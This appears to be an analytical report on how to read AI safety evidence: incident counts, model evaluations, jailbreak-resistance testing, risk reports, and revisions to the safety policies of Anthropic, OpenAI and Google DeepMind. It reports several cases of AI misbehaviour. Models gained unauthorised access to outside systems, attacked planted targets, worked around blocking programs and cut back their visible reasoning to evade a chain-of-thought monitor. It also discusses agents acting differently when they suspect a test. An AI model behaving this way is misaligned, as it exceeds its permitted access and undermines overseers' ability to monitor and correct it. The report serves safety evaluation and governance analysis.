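reported incidents = use × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

Suppose reported incidents double while use quadruples:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 billion | 4 billion |
| Reported incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Reported incidents per billion uses | 100 | 50 |

The number of reported incidents has doubled from 100 to 200, but the rate has halved. Changes in the share of incidents reported can distort both trends. If journalists and officials reported 25% of incidents in the first year and 50% in the second, the true number was 400 in both years and the true rate fell by three quarters. If that share instead fell from 50% to 25%, the true number rose from 200 to 800 and the true rate didn't change.

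The share of incidents that are reported has probably been rising. Journalists are more likely to report a minor incident when the subject is in the news, and by September 2026 a US Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing called "Rogue AI", where METR's president described recent incidents and patterns across the industry (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Laws that require companies to report serious incidents would also add cases that outsiders would otherwise never hear about.

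The number of incidents per use better reflects how careful developers are, while the total number better reflects how much harm people suffer. Both are hard to compare across years, because a "use" in 2023 was typically a question to a chatbot, while a "use" in 2026 may be an agent working alone for a day. The AI Incident Database also keeps adding old cases, so the latest year is usually the least complete. Counting only incidents recorded within a fixed period, such as twelve months after they happened, would give each year's incidents the same amount of time to be added.

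### How hard anyone looks

Even a company with full access to its own records can miss serious incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The company found no other cases as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

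The count rose from three to four because Anthropic searched more thoroughly. The four cases are also not independent, because they all happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the real internet. A chart could therefore show one mistake as a cluster of four incidents.

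A safeguard may fail without causing any known incident. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not cover about 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. Counting harms would not have revealed it either. A simple process indicator, the share of conversations that the filters covered, would have revealed it within days.

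Incident counts also give trivial and alarming incidents equal weight. In its June progress report, METR (2026) instead rated incidents separately on how far an AI agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and on how deceptive it was. A rise in incidents that score high on both would be more worrying than a larger rise in careless mistakes.

### The Hugging Face incident and the test that followed

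Axios reported that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own safety testing, without a person directing the models. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been communicating with one another before the attack. The incident centred on hard problems from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag.

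OpenAI then designed a test for this kind of failure. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. Reaching this flag took effort but was easier than solving the assigned problem. A well-behaved model should leave it alone, however often its legitimate attempts fail. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. The system card gives a higher figure for Sol, 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort.

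Astra also did better than Sol on OpenAI's other tests of this kind:

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the planted system | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tries to get round a program that has blocked its command | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Follows improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
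| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI designed most of these tests to provoke failures, so the percentages are not estimates of everyday behaviour. The last row comes closest to such an estimate. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to its models, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had Sol and Astra each generate a replacement while another model simulated the software tools. A monitoring program flagged 73 serious cases for Sol and 34 for Astra. This is much better evidence than an incident count because both models faced the same tasks, so growth in use can't explain the difference.

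### Better behaviour that is harder to check

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Astra's chain of thought contains less evidence of misbehaviour, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. When OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less and escaped detection. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring.

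The two findings are connected, because the program that flagged misbehaviour in the coding tasks relied on the chain of thought:

measured misbehaviour = true misbehaviour × share that the monitor detects

Suppose two models each misbehave 100 times, and the monitor catches 80 cases from the older model but only 40 from the newer one. Measured misbehaviour would halve even though the newer model misbehaved just as often. Such a large drop in detection is probably not the whole explanation for Astra's results. OpenAI found that highly destructive actions would often be visible without the model's reasoning. Subtler misbehaviour is harder to detect that way. For example, if a model deliberately did poor work on a safety research project, its actions might look like honest mistakes.

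A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, but the exclusion removes only the tasks in which a model wrote down its suspicion.

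Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. Astra never attacked the planted system in OpenAI's test, but it attacked outside software projects in some of UK AISI's simulated exercises. It often asked for permission to take certain actions, and sometimes went ahead after only automated replies. The attacks would be less alarming if Astra had correctly recognised a simulation, but a model that attacks only what it believes is fake is still dangerous if it can be mistaken. UK AISI noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting out of bounds in real incidents.

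### Why the scores rarely form a series

In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. It dropped two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models scored too well on them, and it increased the number of categories of misbehaviour it tracks from six to eleven. Within three weeks of Astra's release, it updated some of the alignment tests again. Each change may have improved the measurement, but together they leave few scores that a reader can compare across more than one or two models.

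New tests can also favour new models because of how the tests are built. OpenAI created one set of prompts by using attack programs to find ways to defeat its earlier models, and says that low scores for those models are therefore expected. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, independently and at random. If a researcher builds a test from the 100 prompts that defeated the older model, that model fails all of them while the newer one fails about ten, so the newer model appears ten times safer. Adding an equal number of prompts chosen because they defeated the newer model would remove this bias.

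Shared benchmarks would make comparison easier, but few companies use them for safety. Stanford HAI found that almost all the developers of seven leading models published results on the same capability tests. In its table for safety and related subjects, most entries were empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the benchmarks. Even with a shared test, changes in which models are included can distort comparisons over time. On a leaderboard that measures how often models add false information to summaries, the top models had error rates of 1.3% to 2.9% one year and 1.8% to 5.4% the next, but they were different models.

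Replacing a test that has become too easy can be expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, one that would use serious, unpublished security flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

OpenAI runs the previous model on the new tests, which at least gives a fair comparison between consecutive models, apart from the bias towards new models. To compare models over a longer period, an outside body could run every new model on a fixed set of private tests, and add harder tests separately.

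### How hard safeguards are to defeat

UK AISI tests safeguards by trying to get past them, usually in cooperation with the companies. It measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests related to biological weapons, the experts needed 10 minutes with one system and more than seven hours with the other.

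This comparison is strong evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but it covers only two systems in one of the best-defended areas. UK AISI found much less progress in other areas and at some other companies. It also defeated the safeguards of every system it had tested, so the improvement is in how much effort an attack takes.

Unlike most outcome indicators, safeguard strength seems to depend mainly on what the developer does. UK AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack (R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for about 10% of the variation). The effort a company put into its defences appeared to matter far more. A clear fall in safeguard strength at one company would therefore be fairly good evidence that the company had become less careful.

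Attackers also improve. In February 2026 UK AISI published an automated technique that works against the best-defended systems. If a safeguard that took seven hours to defeat in 2025 takes one hour in 2026, the safeguard may be unchanged and the attackers' tools better. Testers could distinguish better tools from a weaker safeguard by attacking an old system again with the new tools.

The average strength of safeguards can be misleading, because an attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough for the job. The research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions in July 2026, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the estimated cost of defeating their safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. If the company with the best-protected model doubled the cost of defeating its safeguards, the industry average would rise sharply,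 but attacking the least protected model would cost the same as before. Researchers should report the minimum cost for each level of capability as well as the average.

### The argument that competition has improved alignment

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2026) argues that the pressure to release better models has also pushed companies to build better tools for making those models behave well. His main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor that tries to draw out deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour from a model in realistic conversations, which a second model then scores. Scores for Anthropic's models improved substantially during 2025, and those for Google's and OpenAI's models also improved significantly.

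Rinehart borrows from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies discover what is safe mostly by trying things and correcting mistakes. On this view, a company learns something from each model it releases and audits that makes the next correction easier, and stopping development would give up that knowledge. This is a serious argument against judging companies by their promises alone, since a company could weaken its promise to pause while its models became better behaved.

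The evidence that competition caused the improvement is weaker. Rinehart does not compare companies facing more competition with companies facing less, and he calls xAI "a different story altogether", although it competes in the same market. Competition could plausibly reduce the failures that customers notice, but it gives companies less reason to prevent failures too rare for customers to have seen.

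Using Petri's scores as both a target and a measure also creates a problem. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, welcomed the auditor as the first alignment metric that the company could "hill-climb on", meaning it could keep adjusting its models to raise the score. Some of those adjustments will make models safer in general, but others may only improve their behaviour in the kinds of situation the auditor creates. Testing models with a separate auditor that companies never use in development would help show how much of the improvement is general.

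Critics of this optimism can also reply that frequent failures are weak evidence about rare, catastrophic ones. Suppose a model causes 1,000 minor failures and one severe failure in a year, and the developer then prevents 90% of the minor ones. Total failures drop from 1,001 to 101, but the severe risk is the same. OpenAI's coding results have this limitation. The highest level on its severity scale is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Neither Sol nor Astra received a flag at that level, so the comparison shows no improvement there.

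A result of zero also leaves more room for failure than it seems to. If a model fails with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a common rule of thumb:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a model completes 10,000 test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures over a billion uses. Even this assumes that real use resembles the test and that the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. Rinehart accepts part of this objection, writing that there is "no guarantee" that the trend will continue as models become much more capable.

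### Low risk without strong safeguards

Anthropic's ratings of the risk of catastrophic harm from its own models have worsened while the audit scores have improved. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned models as "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating was still "very low" in February 2026, but by August it had risen one step to "low". The reports don't cover quite the same models, since the pilot covered deployed models and the August edition included an unreleased one. Still, a company can make its models better behaved by one measure and conclude that they have become more dangerous.

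METR reviewed the August assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

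The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. Some of METR's doubts also appear in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

METR's reasoning can be put in a simple form:

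chance of catastrophe = chance the model is capable of it × chance it tries, if capable × chance safeguards fail, if it tries

The numbers below are invented:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capable of causing a catastrophe | 1% | 50% |
| Tries, if capable | 10% | 5% |
| Safeguards fail, if it tries | 50% | 25% |
| **Chance of catastrophe** | 0.05% | 0.625% |

In the first year the risk is low even though the safeguards fail half the time. In the second year the developer has halved both the chance that the model tries and the chance that the safeguards fail, yet the risk is 12.5 times as high. Someone who judged the developer by the level of risk would conclude that its standards had collapsed, when they had improved. Someone could just as easily overrate a company whose models are too weak to do much damage. Its record can be clean even if its safeguards are poor, and will stay clean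 until its models improve.

Waiting for bad outcomes would often mean acting too late, so some thresholds serve as early warnings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) examined the danger that AI could rapidly speed up research, including AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Six months earlier, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the same danger. An assessment can reach a reasonable conclusion without enough evidence, and an outcome indicator records only the conclusion.

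### When to trust each kind of indicator

Outcome indicators work best for failures that are common and easy to see, such as false statements, unauthorised purchases or deleted files. Researchers can measure these failures by giving each model the same tasks. A well-designed test of this kind is better evidence than the number of safety staff, and a developer that reaches the same result with fewer staff or less testing time deserves no criticism.

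Process indicators matter more when harm would be rare, delayed or irreversible, because the outcome becomes visible too late to act on. People judge nuclear power stations partly by their inspections for the same reason. But process indicators are only useful if the process prevents harm, which needs separate evidence. UK AISI's results provide some for one case, showing that companies that put more effort into their defences tend to have models that are harder to misuse. There is no comparable evidence that an extra week of outside testing prevents a given number of accidents.

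Using both kinds together narrows down the possible explanations:

| | Outcomes improve | Outcomes get worse |
|---|---|---|
| **More precautions** | Safety has probably improved, unless models have learned to recognise the tests | Models have become more dangerous, use has grown, or people are finding more of the failures |
| **Fewer precautions** | The company has better methods, its tests have become less reliable, or it has been lucky | Safety has probably declined, and lower standards are a likely cause |

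Comparing precautions with outcomes works only if both concern the same danger. More staff working on biological risks can't explain a fall in false statements, nor does that fall make up for a gap in the biological filters. The outcomes also have to be measured by someone other than the people who set the precautions, or at least with tests that outsiders can repeat. Otherwise, a company that loosens its monitoring will record fewer failures and appear to have improved its methods.

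## Telling lowered standards from changed risk assessments and better methods

A company that loosens a safety rule may be accepting more risk, may have come to believe that the danger is smaller than it thought, or may have found a better way to control it. The edit to the text can look the same in all three cases, so even a careful count of weakened commitments can't show which explanation is right. Finding out requires looking at what else the company did and published.

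### Three reasons to loosen a rule

Imagine a company that will accept a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that its model causes a disaster. It estimates that the chance would be 1 in 100 without safeguards, so it requires safeguards that cut the risk by 90%. A year later, it lowers the requirement to 80%. Either its tolerance for risk or its estimate of the danger could have changed:

| | Estimated risk without safeguards | Required reduction | Remaining risk |
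|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 1 in 100 | 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Company accepts more risk | 1 in 100 | 80% | 2 in 1,000 |
| Company thinks the danger is smaller | 1 in 200 | 80% | 1 in 1,000 |

A better method would change a different part of the rule. Suppose the company used to need 20 days of manual testing to achieve the 90% reduction, and an automated system now achieves it in five. The company can then cut the required testing by three quarters without changing the remaining risk.

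Outsiders can see a company's new rule but rarely the risk estimates behind it. If the company is accepting more risk, any estimates it does publish should stay level or rise while its precautions weaken. It is also likely to change the rule when the old one has become expensive, and it will probably cite cost, feasibility or its rivals.

A company that relaxes its rules because it now thinks the danger is smaller should be able to cite new results, such as a trial in which its model gave novices little help with a dangerous task. It should also tighten its rules at other times, because new evidence will sometimes show that the danger is greater than it thought. Other companies with similar models would have the same reason to relax their rules.

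A company with a better method should be able to name it and show that it protects people at least as well as the old one. Outside testers should find the safeguards no easier to defeat than before.

Companies sometimes also say that they changed a rule because it was badly designed or impossible to follow. This may be a good reason to change it, but it doesn't show that the danger is smaller or better controlled. If the company ends up with less protection against the same danger, it is accepting more risk than it promised.

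### Six tests

These predictions suggest six tests:

| Test | Company accepts more risk | Company sees less danger | Company has a better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it publish new evidence? | Little or none | Yes, about the danger | Yes, about the safeguard |
| Would the old rule have blocked a release that was about to happen? | Often | Only by coincidence | Sometimes |
| Do its rules also become stricter when the evidence worsens? | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
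| Did it put a substitute in place? | No, or a weaker one | It needs none | Yes, at least as strong |
| Does it cite competitors? | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| Do outsiders with access agree? | They see more risk than before | They agree about the danger | They agree about the safeguard |

No single test is decisive. The timing of a revision is especially easy to misread, because companies now release models so often that almost any revision will come shortly before a launch. Timing is useful evidence only if the old rule would have blocked or delayed that launch.

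A small revision by Anthropic in May 2025 comes close to meeting that condition. The company's next security standard, ASL-3, specified how well it had to protect a model from theft. On 14 May, according to its change log, Anthropic widened the group of insiders it was not required to stop under the standard. Eight days later, it announced that it was applying the standard to Claude Opus 4. Some staff had believed that ASL-3 required protection against even skilled employees with authorised access. Karnofsky (2026), an Anthropic employee who later led the rewriting of the whole policy, says in the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that such protection would have been unrealistic in the time available. Whether the edit removed an obstacle to the release or clarified the standard depends on whether those staff had read the old text correctly.

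A company that cites its rivals gives direct evidence of its motive, but the test about competitors can miss a company that has them in mind without saying so. In October 2025, none of the published frameworks explicitly named competitive disadvantage as a reason to limit safeguards, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit in London.

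The tests can be tried on three well-known revisions:

| Revision | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only while Anthropic is in the lead |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | No clause on rivals; persuasion is a tracked category | "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require"; persuasion is no longer tracked |
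| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. It also promised to delete a model's files in some circumstances. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped both promises. Anthropic now promises to delay only if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

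Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its tests had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a large laboratory trial had not clearly shown that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards that more capable models would need. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

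Anthropic also argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

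Karnofsky emphasises flaws in the old policy's design. He says that neither a belief that current models were highly dangerous nor a recent loss of hope in regulation prompted the change. Anthropic's leaders thought that models might well reach the higher thresholds within two years, and the old policy would then have required a pause that could last for years. He says this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he thinks the promise to pause was distorting its assessments.

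Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely see a broken promise, thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A reader responding to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked most about safety. Gallagher notes that two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

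The tests mostly suggest that Anthropic accepted more risk. It did not claim that the danger had shrunk, and its biological results had made it harder to argue that the risk was low. It openly cited competitors. It also didn't claim to have found a way to control the most dangerous models well enough to make a pause unnecessary.

The timing is less clear. Two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one. But crossing the old threshold would not have triggered an automatic pause. It would have required Anthropic to explain in writing the risks from misaligned models and how it had reduced them. Anthropic had also just published a report on the risk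 of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which included some of the same material. Karnofsky had been pushing for the revision for about a year, and argues that dropping the promise at the last possible moment would have sent a worse signal to other companies.

In place of its old promise to pause, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a GovAI assessment, Williams and Freund value the extra transparency but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that outside review of the reports is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. These substitutes also don't limit risk the way a pause would have, because Anthropic can describe an unacceptable risk in a report and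 still go on to take it.

Anthropic may still be more honest in the reports than it was in the old assessments, because it no longer has to stop work if it reaches an unwelcome conclusion. Its risk rating had risen by August 2026, which fits Karnofsky's argument, but the models had also become more capable, which could also explain the rise. METR's broad agreement with the August rating was about the risk at that time, not whether Anthropic was right to drop the pause.

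How much protection the change removed is also disputed. A footnote in the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same threshold without equivalent ones, so Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. They also point out that Anthropic has not lowered any safeguard already in use. In their view, the revision changed Anthropic's default commitment. Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards for future models, which it could weaken if rivals lagged behind, whereas it now promises less but will do more if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Their view of the revision was negative at first and became more favourable, but they still think it made the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely.

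Anthropic has since published four smaller revisions, none of which restored the unconditional pause. In version 3.1, it stated more clearly that it remained free to pause if it chose. Version 3.2 tightened the policy by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company from outside the board, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Versions 3.3 and 3.4 mainly concern thresholds and procedures. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic still writes that it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

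### OpenAI's clause on rivals and the end of persuasion tracking

Before April 2025, OpenAI's framework had no provision for responding to weaker safeguards elsewhere. The new clause applies if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that type of danger, but only if it:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened
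- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's
- shares information to support that claim

The clause permits OpenAI to accept more risk from its own models in a specified situation. OpenAI's reason is that a rival's release could raise the level of risk in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. The clause doesn't rest on new evidence about the danger or on a better safeguard. OpenAI wrote the last two conditions "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

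Adding the clause weakened the written standard, because it lets OpenAI do something it previously could not. Practice changes only if OpenAI uses the clause. The company has promised to announce any use, which gives outsiders a definite sign to watch for, and these documents rarely provide one. The clause appears to have stayed in force, since the only later version of OpenAI's framework in Zhu's collection, which runs to September 2026, is a copy with corrected typography.

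In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the danger that a model could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale. It said it would handle this outside the framework, by limiting uses such as political campaigning and by investigating misuse. This is closer to a claim about better methods, but testing measures how persuasive a model is before release, while usage rules restrict what customers do with it afterwards. An investigation might catch someone running a propaganda campaign, but it would do little about a model that manipulated its users without being asked to.

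To support the change, OpenAI would need to show that these measures control the danger at least as well as tracking it under the framework did. A reliable way to notice if the danger grew would also help. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI's first framework included a "dedicated workstream" for finding and adding new categories of risk. When they scored the newer frameworks, no company got more than 10% for commitments to look for unknown risks.

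OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework later included manipulation again. OpenAI wrote that document to meet legal requirements, so this may reflect the law more than a changed view of the risk.

### Judging risk relative to competitors

As in OpenAI's clause, companies often measure marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI, the models available in 2023, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because the absolute probability of a catastrophe is hard to estimate, but they are concerned about using competitors as the baseline. Of the thirteen organisations with a published framework in October 2025, they found at least six that did this explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

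If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, strong safeguards on a company's own model may be very burdensome and prevent nothing. To justify lowering its safeguards on these grounds, the company has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Companies struggle to assess even their own models, and rivals may exaggerate what a model can do or keep its safeguards secret. Competitive pressure also gives a company a reason to err in its own favour.

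Even with perfect information, the argument holds only for some kinds of harm. It holds for deliberate misuse only if attackers know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing by using two models together. Accidents are different because they depend on how many people use each model.

The table shows this with invented numbers for two companies, each with 100 million users. Company B has weak safeguards. An attacker succeeds 10% of the time with its model, and the model causes 5 serious accidents per million users. Company A has strong safeguards, so its figures are 2% and 1 per million. Company A then lowers its safeguards to match Company B's.

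| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' success rate, if all of them use B's model while it is easier | 10% | 10% |
| Attackers' success rate, if half of them know only A's model | 6% | 10% |
| Serious accidents | 600 | 1,000 |

Company A's decision adds no risk only in the first row. The argument is weaker still for loss of control, because every risky model is another chance for something to go wrong. If each model independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2% with two models and 9.6% with ten. It could be higher if escaped models helped one another.

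Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which this reasoning could push standards down. One is a sudden fall, in which the least careful company sets the baseline and the others lower their safeguards to avoid a disadvantage. The other is a gradual fall. Suppose every company will release a model if it adds no more than 1% to the existing level of risk. After 20 releases that each add the full 1%, the total has risen by 22% (1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22), although every company kept to its rule. If the limit were instead 5% above the level on a fixed date, the fifth of these releases would exceed it.

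OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits a sudden fall, because its safeguards could drop almost to that developer's level but not below it. The promise does less to prevent a gradual decline, since the other developer's safeguards may also be weakening. Meta's 2025 framework had a different weakness, which was that it treated a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophe would not happen "without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither would count as critical, because the other could cause the same catastrophe.

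Other industries mostly use comparisons to set a minimum level of safety rather than to justify weaker safeguards. European transport regulation, for example, has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. The GovAI brief points out that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to let it relax maintenance because a competitor had more crashes. The EU Code seems to allow companies to compare their protection against theft with that of openly available models, but it is unclear whether they may do the same for other safeguards.

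The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has acknowledged that marginal reasoning could lead to "risk creep", but has also pointed out that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. Comparisons with rivals can also raise standards. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are more effective and similar in cost. Companies also have a legal reason to be cautious about using these clauses, since a court may be less forgiving of a company that recognised a danger, protected against it and then removed the protection.

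### Google DeepMind's missing "2x"

Google DeepMind's research threshold is the hardest of the three cases to interpret because the company gave no specific reason for changing it. The company said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities, but it had removed the only number from this one.

Removing the number made the threshold vaguer, but not necessarily higher. Suppose AI progressed by one unit a year from 2010 to 2019 and by three units a year from 2020 to 2024. Double the 2020–2024 rate would be six units a year. But "historical rates" could refer to the average over all fifteen years, which is about 1.7 units a year. Double that is about 3.3, so the new threshold would apply sooner. However, Google DeepMind can now choose the period and decide what counts as "substantially", so it can also interpret the threshold as much higher.

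The company may have had a good technical reason, since there is no agreed unit for AI progress and a figure of 2x can suggest more precision than the measurements support. But a number still seems workable. Anthropic's version 3.4 keeps a doubling as one way of crossing the threshold, and defines the baseline as the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. In its example, if baseline progress multiplies a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, doubling the rate means multiplying it by 81, which is two years of growth in one. The number reduces Anthropic's discretion, but Anthropic still has to judge whether automated research plausibly caused the acceleration.

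Other changes in the same revision can help explain why a company changed a threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had also made its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks less precise. For example, it replaced a reference to a "self-replicating CBRN agent" (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) with "uplift in reference scenarios". A general preference for flexible wording would explain the changes to both the automated research and biological thresholds, while new evidence about automated research would explain only the first. That preference could come from experience with rigid definitions or from a wish for more freedom.

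Google DeepMind wrote in version 2.0 that its adoption of some precautions might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line from version 3.0 but added the clause on risk relative to competitors. These passages show that competitors influenced how the company thought about releases, but they don't show that competitors were the reason it removed the number.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro about eight weeks after the revision, but this timing tells us little because no public evidence shows that the old threshold would have delayed the release. Version 3.1, from April 2026, strengthened more existing commitments than it weakened, so the company's revisions don't always loosen its rules. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening unless companies publish their reasons, and it remains unclear which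 of the two this threshold change was.

### How far one revision should change a reader's mind

An ambiguous revision can still be evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much it should count:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the company lowered its standard ÷ chance of it if the company did not)

Suppose a company has loosened a rule, and a fair-minded reader thinks the company is equally likely to be accepting more risk or to have an innocent reason (a new view of the danger or a better method). The odds that it is accepting more risk are 1 to 1. The reader then notices that the company removed a number without explanation, and judges that this is three times as likely if the company is accepting more risk than if it has an innocent reason. The odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

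To see the same result with counts, suppose that 100 of 200 loosened rules come from companies accepting more risk and the other 100 have innocent reasons. In 60 of the first group and 20 of the second, the company removes a number from the rule without explaining why. Of those 80 cases, 60 (75%) involve a company accepting more risk.

That is a real change of opinion, but it leaves a one-in-four chance that the company had an innocent reason. The result also depends on what the reader believed beforehand:

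| Belief before | After one such observation | After two independent ones |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 69% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
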